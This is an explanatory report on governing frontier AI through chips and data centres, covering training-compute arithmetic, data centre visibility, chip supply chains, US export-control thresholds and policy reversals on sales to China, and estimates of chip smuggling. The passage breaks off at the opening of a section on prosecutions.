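# Regulating AI chips and data centres to govern frontier model development

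## What a frontier training run needs and why that makes it visible

Compute governance, where "compute" is short for computing power, means overseeing or limiting artificial intelligence through the hardware on which developers train and run their models. This hardware is mainly specialised chips made by a handful of companies. Developers install hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres with the electricity demand of a city. A government that wants to influence the most capable systems, usually called frontier models, can regulate chip sales, the construction and power supply of data centres, the rental of computing time, or the amount of computation that goes into a model. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Researchers have proposed controls that go much further, including some built into the chips.

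These measures assume that training a frontier model takes so much equipment that outsiders can find and count it, and that whoever controls the supply can withhold it. The assumption is sound for the equipment but weaker for the training run itself, because the run is one of many jobs in data centres that look much the same from outside whatever their chips are computing.

### Chips, networks and heat

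A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) arranged in grids. To process text, a computer turns it into numbers and multiplies them by one grid after another. During training, the computer also compares the result with the right answer, adjusts each parameter to reduce the error, and moves on to the next batch of text. This whole process, from random parameters to a finished model, is called a training run. Running the finished model is called inference.

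The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it requires, each a single multiplication or addition. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every word fragment in the training text. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters trained on 80 trillion fragments would therefore need nearly 5 x 10^26 FLOP.

An AI accelerator does thousands of multiplications at once, but is less flexible than an ordinary processor, which is good at long sequences of varied instructions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies such chips by their circuits dedicated to multiplying grids of numbers, fast memory that keeps those circuits supplied with data, and support for short number formats of 16 or 8 bits, which sacrifice precision for speed. The usual reference chip is the Nvidia H100, which performs about 10^15 operations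 per second in the 16-bit format. Analysts convert mixed collections of chips into "H100-equivalents" so that they can add them up.

A single AI chip is far too slow for a frontier training run and has too little memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, before counting any working data. Developers therefore split the model across many chips, each of which holds a part and passes its intermediate results to the next. They run many copies of this split model, each on a different share of the training text. At the end of every step, the copies combine their corrections to the parameters so that they all start the next step with identical parameters. The network between the chips carries both the intermediate results and the corrections, and for a trillion-parameter model the corrections alone amount to terabytes per step.

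An accelerator does nothing useful while it waits for data, so developers pay for very fast links between chips and pack them close together to form a cluster. Even in a good cluster, much of the chips' rated speed goes to waste; Pilz and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 40% of it.

Closely packed chips produce a lot of heat in a small space. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research organisation Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia cabinet holds 72 accelerators and draws more than 100 kilowatts on half a square metre of floor. A cabinet in a data centre for other work commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove that much heat from an AI cabinet, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers outside the building then release the heat into the air.

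A developer who doubles the number of chips needs roughly twice the grid connection and twice the cooling plant, because the data centre's other power demands scale with the chips' demand. For a recent Nvidia system, Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server raises power demand to 1.53 times that of the accelerators alone. Switches and other computing equipment multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4. The data centre therefore draws about 2.44 times as much power as its accelerators, which use only about 41% of the electricity.

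### One run, worked through

Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took around 5 x 10^26 FLOP on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. An example of the same scale shows how the quantities hang together. The duration of a run is the total number of operations divided by the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the utilisation:

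5 x 10^26 / (100,000 x 10^15 x 0.4) = 1.25 x 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

A single chip would need almost 40,000 years to complete the example run. Pilz and colleagues put xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis at 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts (MW), which is 1.5 kilowatts a chip with cooling included. At that rate, the example run needs about 150 MW, the average demand of some 125,000 American households, continuously for almost five months. A developer could use a tenth of the chips and 15 MW, but the run would then take four years, and competitors would have released several generations of better models by the end of it.

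By late 2026, a site of this size is no longer remarkable. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, first at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's figures cover only the computing equipment. Without cooling, the site in the example would draw about 107 MW, and New Carlisle has nearly ten times that. Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so error could not plausibly explain the difference.

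In May 2026, Meta's Prometheus site had the most computing power of any data centre, about 760,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count. If Meta used the whole site for the example run at 40% utilisation, the run would take 19 days.

The example became outdated quickly because leading AI supercomputers were growing so fast. Pilz and colleagues collected data on some 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the leading ones from 2019 to early 2025. Each year, computing performance grew 2.5-fold, through 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the speed per chip. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold and power demand doubled. Power demand grew more slowly than performance because performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year. Extended to June 2026, these trends gave a leading system of 300,000 chips that would need 600 MW.

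The largest sites have since outgrown that projection. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* page gives a doubling time of ten months for the electrical power record. Pilz and colleagues used a different method, capturing only 10–20% of global capacity and describing trends in the ten leading systems rather than the record holder, so the apparent acceleration may be partly an artefact. Even so, a size limit in a regulation goes out of date quickly. The first AI supercomputers passed 100 MW in 2024, and two years later Epoch AI normally tracks a site only if its computing equipment will need at least roughly that much power at full build-out.

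### Four properties of compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the standard argument for regulating hardware rather than the other ingredients of AI. They claim that compute is detectable, excludable (an owner can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and that it comes from a concentrated supply chain. They rated the other inputs, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on the same properties:

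| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings are the researchers' judgement rather than measurements. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, an unusually compute-intensive branch of AI, tilts the analysis towards compute.

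The best evidence that large data centres can be detected is recent and comes from Epoch AI, which has no powers of inspection. It locates them from news reports, building permits, company disclosures and commercial satellite images. Chillers have to stand outdoors, so Epoch AI can often infer a site's power from the visible cooling equipment. It has also applied the method outside the United States. In November 2026 it estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which it regards as the largest site by that measure.

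Epoch AI's database is still far from complete. In September 2026 its 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so the missing ones are probably mostly smaller. But Epoch AI says that data centres become harder to find below a certain size, and a site big enough for the 145-day example is close to that size. A government could also build a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they knew of no AI supercomputer in such a place.

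A data centre large enough to train a frontier model may be doing other work. The halls on one campus may not share a network, and the operator can divide them among customers. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments and abandoned models, and inference for customers uses additional compute. A regulator can learn from the road or from satellite images that somebody could train a frontier model at a site, but needs the operator's records or some way of checking the computation to learn whether anybody is doing so.

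Hardware differs from information most in its excludability, meaning that its holder can keep others from using it. While one developer is using a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity, and whoever holds the chip can always cut its power. Once data or algorithms are published, any number of people can use them and nobody can cut off access. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A trained model is similarly hard to restrict. Its parameters, known as weights, take up two terabytes in the trillion-parameter example and would fit on a portable drive, and a thief who copied them would leave the original in place.

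Running a single copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so anyone who has the weights avoids most of the hardware requirement. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue for acting during development, because a regulator who waits until deployment may have to find copies on machines too small to notice, run by people who ignore the law. Hardware controls work best before a model exists and lose much of their effect once others have its weights.

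Compute is also fairly easy to count. Chips have serial numbers and published specifications, and multiplying a few figures gives a cluster's capacity, as in the example above. But a chip's rated speed depends on the number format. An H100 performs 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and nearly twice as many with 8-bit numbers. This is one reason the US export rules use total processing performance, which multiplies speed by bit length. Utilisation also varies, and outsiders have to guess it.

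The number of operations used in training is only a proxy for what regulators care about. Algorithms improve every year, so the same amount of computation produces more capable models, and some specialised models with dangerous uses need little compute. Sastry and colleagues accept both points, and think that control of compute may often determine when a capability spreads, and to whom, rather than whether it spreads.

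### Who makes the hardware

The fourth property, concentration, is easiest to judge by following a chip through production. Production begins with lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that produce it. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think older equipment can also make high-end chips, though considerably less efficiently.

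ASML's customers are foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of advanced AI chips. According to figures cited by Sastry and colleagues, in 2020 it held about 90% of the contract market for what were then the most advanced generations of chips, and Samsung held the rest. An accelerator also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A manufacturer then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a shared, densely wired base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC does most of this work too, so a shortage of packaging capacity can delay finished accelerators even when there are enough processors.

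Nvidia's chips provided a little over 60% of the computing power of all AI chips at the start of 2026, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's estimates. Chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres made up most of the remainder. Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the family that includes the H100, but that figure excludes Google's and Amazon's chips. Google and Amazon also depend on TSMC, and through TSMC on ASML, so the difference matters little to a regulator acting further up the supply chain.

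The last link in the supply chain is the companies that own the data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental of computing power outside China, and Meta, Oracle and SpaceXAI also own some of the largest sites. The company that owns a site is often not the one that develops models there. According to Epoch AI's records, Anthropic uses Amazon's New Carlisle site and OpenAI uses Oracle's Abilene site. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China had 15%.

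A rule's effect depends on where in this chain it applies. A restriction on ASML or TSMC affects nearly every advanced chip in the world, but neither company can know who will eventually use those chips or what they will train. A cloud company knows its customers, or can find out who they are, but there are many more cloud companies and a customer can move between them. The chain's main firms are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so no single government has authority over all of it.

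The concentration isn't permanent either. Sastry and colleagues point out that controls give their targets a reason to build their own supply chain. The Horinger site runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. China's difficulty in making or importing lithography machines has so far held that effort back. New entrants anywhere face the costs and delays that protect the incumbents, so the supply chain's structure is likely to change slowly.

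### The comparison with uranium

People who favour hardware controls often compare AI chips with nuclear material, an analogy Sastry and colleagues work out in some detail. A nuclear programme turns ore into enriched uranium through a slow, expensive industrial process, and the product can fuel a reactor or a bomb. An AI developer turns computation into a model that may be useful or dangerous. In both cases the bottleneck is physical plant, and governments have tracked nuclear facilities for decades with export licences, serial numbers, inspections and careful records of who holds what.

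Chips look easier to control than nuclear dual-use goods in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinates nuclear export rules, oversees dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

A chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. Inspectors use the number of centrifuges in a country to estimate its "breakout time", the shortest period in which it could produce enough material for a weapon. The 145-day example uses the same kind of calculation, dividing the total work required by the capacity of the installed machines. This part of the analogy holds, and it supports keeping a count of large clusters.

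AI chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material. Uranium enriched to 90% has few uses besides weapons, so an inspector who finds it learns a lot about its owner's intentions. Accelerators are used to forecast the weather, sort photographs and answer customer enquiries, and a hall full of them could be there for any of these purposes. Chips are also far more numerous than centrifuges. Epoch AI's analysis *Largest AI Data Center* puts sales through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Chips emit no radiation, so customs officers have no equivalent of the detectors that pick up nuclear material at a port.

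The commercial value of AI chips also makes them harder to control. Colossus cost about $7 billion in hardware, or some $35,000 for each chip and its share of the other equipment, and a single accelerator is small enough to carry and easy to resell. Enriched uranium has a civilian market too, but its buyers are the operators of a few hundred power reactors. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Controls that delay or block sales therefore lose companies a lot of business, and some of the world's richest companies oppose them.

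The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest for the finished product. A state that steals a weapon design still has to enrich the uranium, which has stopped most of those that tried. A trained model contains the results of the whole industrial process in a form that anyone can copy, and even an accurate inventory of chips does not track the copies. Sastry and colleagues warn that once a model's weights are public, a person with moderate expertise can bypass the computation that went into training it.

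## Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools

Export licensing is the only control on AI hardware that has been in use for several years. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. An exporter has to work out how powerful its chip is, where the chip is going and who owns the buyer, because these determine whether it needs a licence and how likely BIS is to grant one. Another rule extends US jurisdiction to chips made in foreign factories, which is essential because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

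### From chip to licence

The measure of power is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 x (multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions) x (bit length of the numbers)

The TPP formula multiplies by 2 because a multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Nvidia's published speeds already include both, so an H100's TPP is its published speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. At 16 bits the chip performs 989 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (989 x 16). At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is the same. If a chip's number formats give different results, the highest one counts.

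The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. The H100's silicon covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. The current thresholds come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which added the density test so that buyers could not get round a limit on big chips by combining many small ones. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 250 square millimetres would be well under the main TPP limit, but its density of 8 would put it in the strictest class.

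| Class | First test | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest (3A090.a) | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Second (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres fall outside both classes if their TPP is below 4,800. BIS revised its policy on sales to China in January 2026, but it changed only how it reviews applications and kept all these thresholds.

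Exporters need a licence to ship to countries that the United States lists over national security, missile proliferation or an arms embargo, unless the country is also on a list of close partners. China is in the embargoed group, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats Macau the same way. For chips in the second class, the 2023 rule let exporters ship to China without a licence if they notified BIS before the first shipment and BIS raised no objection within 25 days. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), BIS's correction to the 2023 rule, moved shipments that need no notice into a separate licence exception.

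Since 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an embargoed country, wherever the chips are going. BIS added this rule because it had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad.

BIS reviews each licence application under one of three standards. Under a presumption of approval it normally grants the licence, under a presumption of denial it normally refuses, and under case-by-case review it starts with no stated leaning. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for China, Macau and companies based there, and a presumption of approval for most other buyers in the listed countries.

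The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to chips made outside the United States. It covers a foreign-made chip if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so an H100 that TSMC makes in Taiwan is subject to US rules even if it never enters the United States. A distributor that wanted to ship the chip to the Singapore office of a Chinese company would need a licence because the office's parent company is Chinese, although the destination alone would not require one. BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial.

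The controls depend on what the exporter knows about its customer, and they cover the movement of chips rather than their use. Chinese developers could therefore rent controlled chips in a foreign data centre without anyone exporting the chips to them. BIS began to close this gap with an interim rule in November 2026.

### Chips designed to the limit

The first version of the control, in October 2022, covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a forerunner of TPP and had links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, then its main data-centre chip, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600. BIS brought the rule into force in stages from 7 October, the day it released the text. It later defended the haste, saying that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

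The first rule covered only chips that met conditions on both processor and link speed, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing only the links. It cut link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and the H800. Slower links hurt training because chips have to exchange corrections at every step, but a slower processor would hurt it much more. BIS acknowledged in 2023 that chips outside the first rule offered training capability nearly comparable to that of controlled chips. It dropped the condition on links, which brought both products under the control.

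Nvidia again designed chips to fit the new limits. The RTX 4090, a card for video games, had a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China, below the limit of 4,800. For data centres it offered the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400. On a die the size of the H100's, that gave a performance density of about 2.9, against a limit of 3.2.

The H20 had only 15% of the H100's processing power but more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from its memory. TPP takes no account of this. When a model writes text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again and again, so bandwidth often limits the speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 was a poor chip for training and a good one for inference. Nvidia's published specifications show the pattern:

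| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Free until the 2023 rule |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
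| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

Nvidia broke no rule by designing chips right up to the export limits. Manufacturers can do this with any numerical limit, but the limit can still have a large effect, as it did with the H20, which was much weaker for training than the H100. The limit that the A800 and H800 were designed to meet was less effective because it restricted the wrong quantity.

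### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company in this way without publishing a rule. The administration said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. In July the administration promised to grant licences after all, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China.

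According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and its rival AMD could sell the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20 and the same processing power as the H100, which the 2022 rule had kept out of China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into law in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS evidently set the limits just above products already on sale. The rule also made it harder to design new chips to fit under the limits, because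 the easier review covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out.

An applicant must show that exports will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places. Military users may not have the chips or remote access to them. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.

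Only exports from the United States qualify for the revised review policy. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), applications to send the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial. A chip from TSMC therefore has to enter the United States before it can go to China. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), US tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds rose at the same time. The government probably meant to collect its 25% through the tariff, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

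Under the rule, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in China can have its application judged on the merits, but one that wants them for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. BIS did not explain the difference, which seems to conflict with the purpose of the controls, since American officials can inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

BIS expected only about a hundred extra applications a year, but a single application could cover a very large number of chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports on licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The total is more than four times the 200,000 chips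 in xAI's Colossus cluster.

No H200s had shipped to China by May, and Beijing may be part of the reason. On the day BIS published the rule, Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

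The administration therefore spent a year opening the Chinese market to chip sales, but few sales followed. Because the approvals were in effect, shipments could have increased if the Chinese government or Nvidia had changed its mind, without any new decision in Washington. Members of Congress who opposed the sales wanted a limit that the administration could not lift on its own.

### The bills in Congress

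The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) reports that negotiators left it out of the final text in December. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support. The January rule includes a weaker version of this requirement, under which the exporter certifies that American orders will not suffer.

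Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, after Trump had allowed the H200 sales. His committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, exporters would need a licence above one threshold and could not sell to countries of concern at all above a higher one. Two congressional committees would have 30 days to review and potentially block a licence, according to The Business Times' *US House panel advances bill to give Congress authority*.

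Mast modelled the review on the procedure for foreign arms sales, which suggests it would be weak. Congress would block a licence by joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and its partners, Trump vetoed them, and neither chamber found the two-thirds majority needed to override him. A review would still make licences public before chips left the country, which might deter some applications. The outright bar on the most powerful chips matters more, because a president could not waive it licence by licence.

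The length of the bill's ban on chip sales has changed. In January Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, understood that the bill would stop sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least two years. Lau and colleagues describe a November version as permanently banning sales of the most advanced chips. On 4 December, after the negotiators had settled, Eastland reported a ban of at least 18 months. The bill also contains provisions against Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres.

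The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking machines, which are already subject to some controls. Since 2022 exporters have needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also requires American citizens and companies to obtain a licence for certain kinds of support to these factories. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and in 2023 it and Japan began to require licences for some less advanced equipment. Much equipment remains outside these controls, and ASML still expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

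Under the MATCH Act, American officials would first negotiate with allies to bring their controls into line. If talks failed, the administration would have to impose the controls on foreign companies itself. ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, would then be subject to American controls, as TSMC has been since 2022. This method is quick, but it uses American law against the governments whose cooperation the controls need, and it gives toolmakers a reason to replace American parts.

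Eastland reports that, under a late concession, companies such as ASML will need American permission to maintain restricted machines that Chinese factories already own. An earlier text of the bill would have barred them from doing so. The change could matter a great deal because chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. A ban on servicing would reduce the output of factories already running, whereas a ban on sales only slows the building of new ones. The bill's effect would now depend on how freely the administration grants permission.

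Both bills were in the Senate's version of the defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which concerns the location of exported chips. Support for them grew in November 2026, after reports that American intelligence agencies suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large Nvidia customer, of working for China. Beijing rejected the claim. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) notes that the White House had supplied some of the wording on remote access but had not endorsed the bills.

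On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the negotiators to accept all three measures. Shortly afterwards he opened a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at which he said that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). As of 4 December the final text of the defence bill had not appeared, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures will probably become law, but the details could still change.

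### The argument over sales to China

The US government justifies the controls on military grounds. BIS argued in 2023 that the most capable AI models could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and guide drones, missiles and cyber attacks. It also argued that China intends to overtake the United States militarily and needs advanced chips to train and run such models. Mast made the same argument to his committee in January, contrasting chips for video games with "the future of military warfare". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared selling H200s to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

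The effect of selling an H200 depends on how many others the buyer has, which is also a reason to doubt that the line should fall between the H200 and Blackwell. A B200 has about 2.3 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H200, so a developer who can buy enough H200s can carry out the same training run with more chips, more electricity and a larger network. Barring the newest generation raises the cost of a frontier model in China, but limiting the total number of chips would have more effect on how many such models Chinese developers can train. The January rule included such a limit, but set it generously, at half of American purchases.

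Opponents of strict controls argue that they are counterproductive. Nvidia and AMD argued in September 2026 that overly broad restrictions would encourage China to develop its own chips faster and would shut American companies out of its market, according to a Politico story relayed by Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. American suppliers would then lose revenue that pays for research, and Chinese developers would write their software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took a similar view in a BIS press release on the January rule, which he said would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump spoke of jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

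Sacks objected to the AI Overwatch Act mainly because it would restrict the president's discretion. He endorsed a post that said the bill would limit Trump's ability to position the United States against China. According to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise selling H200s and that he himself advised the opposite. Sacks's point has some force, because a president who can open and close the market can use that power to bargain, and a statute would take it away. But the bill's supporters can point to the record of 2025 and 2026, in which policy on the H20 changed twice in four months and neither chipmakers nor allied governments could plan around it.

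The economic argument depends on whether Chinese companies would buy American chips instead of Chinese ones or in addition to them. If American chips would replace Chinese ones, sales reduce Huawei's orders and slow its progress. If Beijing will support its own chipmakers whatever Washington does, sales add to China's computing power. Sacks's remark that China was rejecting the H200 is evidence for the second possibility, although the policy he was defending assumed the first. A government that rejects better chips to protect its own industry has already decided to become independent, and more generous licences are unlikely to change that decision.

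Tight controls on chipmaking tools, the subject of the MATCH Act, weaken Nvidia's objection that chip controls help Huawei, because Huawei gains from the orders Nvidia loses only if someone can make the chips to fill them. A ban on chip sales reduces supply at once, while a ban on tools may take years to reduce output, because Chinese factories can keep using the machines they have.

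## How well the chip controls have held

Smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China by the end of 2025, despite the controls. Chinese developers are still short of computing power. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, while the United States has nearly three-quarters. But the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. Supporters of the controls usually point to the compute shortage, while critics point to the smuggling or the small gap between the models.

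### Counting smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers rely on court papers, press investigations and sellers' advertisements. Later estimates build on one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they do not have, and several sellers can advertise the same chips.

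CNAS combined this sort of evidence in a probabilistic model. Its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a newer study, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents in total had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made one estimate from chips that left legitimate supply chains and another from chips on sale in China. The two should roughly agree, because nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages.

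The first estimate starts from alleged diversions totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then guesses what fraction of all diversion has become public, with a central guess of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%. Dividing 282,000 by 25% would give 1.1 million, but Epoch AI's median is 530,000 because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the sales of each. It assumed between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and arrived at a cumulative median of 700,000. With inputs this uncertain, the agreement between the two results is only weak confirmation. The three estimates are also less independent than they look, because Epoch AI took much of its vendor method from CNAS, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who arrived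 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, started from CNAS's 2024 figure.

Trade records provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on vendors or prosecutors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. In the four largest cases on its list, an H100-equivalent cost roughly $15,000 to $25,000. At those prices, the gap would represent about 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone, so a total in the hundreds of thousands is plausible.

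Researchers who count only documented chips find far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS thinks its counts almost certainly understate the total. The findings are more useful as evidence about the buyers, most of which have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. A military laboratory could run a frontier model on a few dozen chips, but could not train one.

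### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed investigation

Two allegations make up about 90% of the list Epoch AI published in April 2026, and no court had ruled on either by then.

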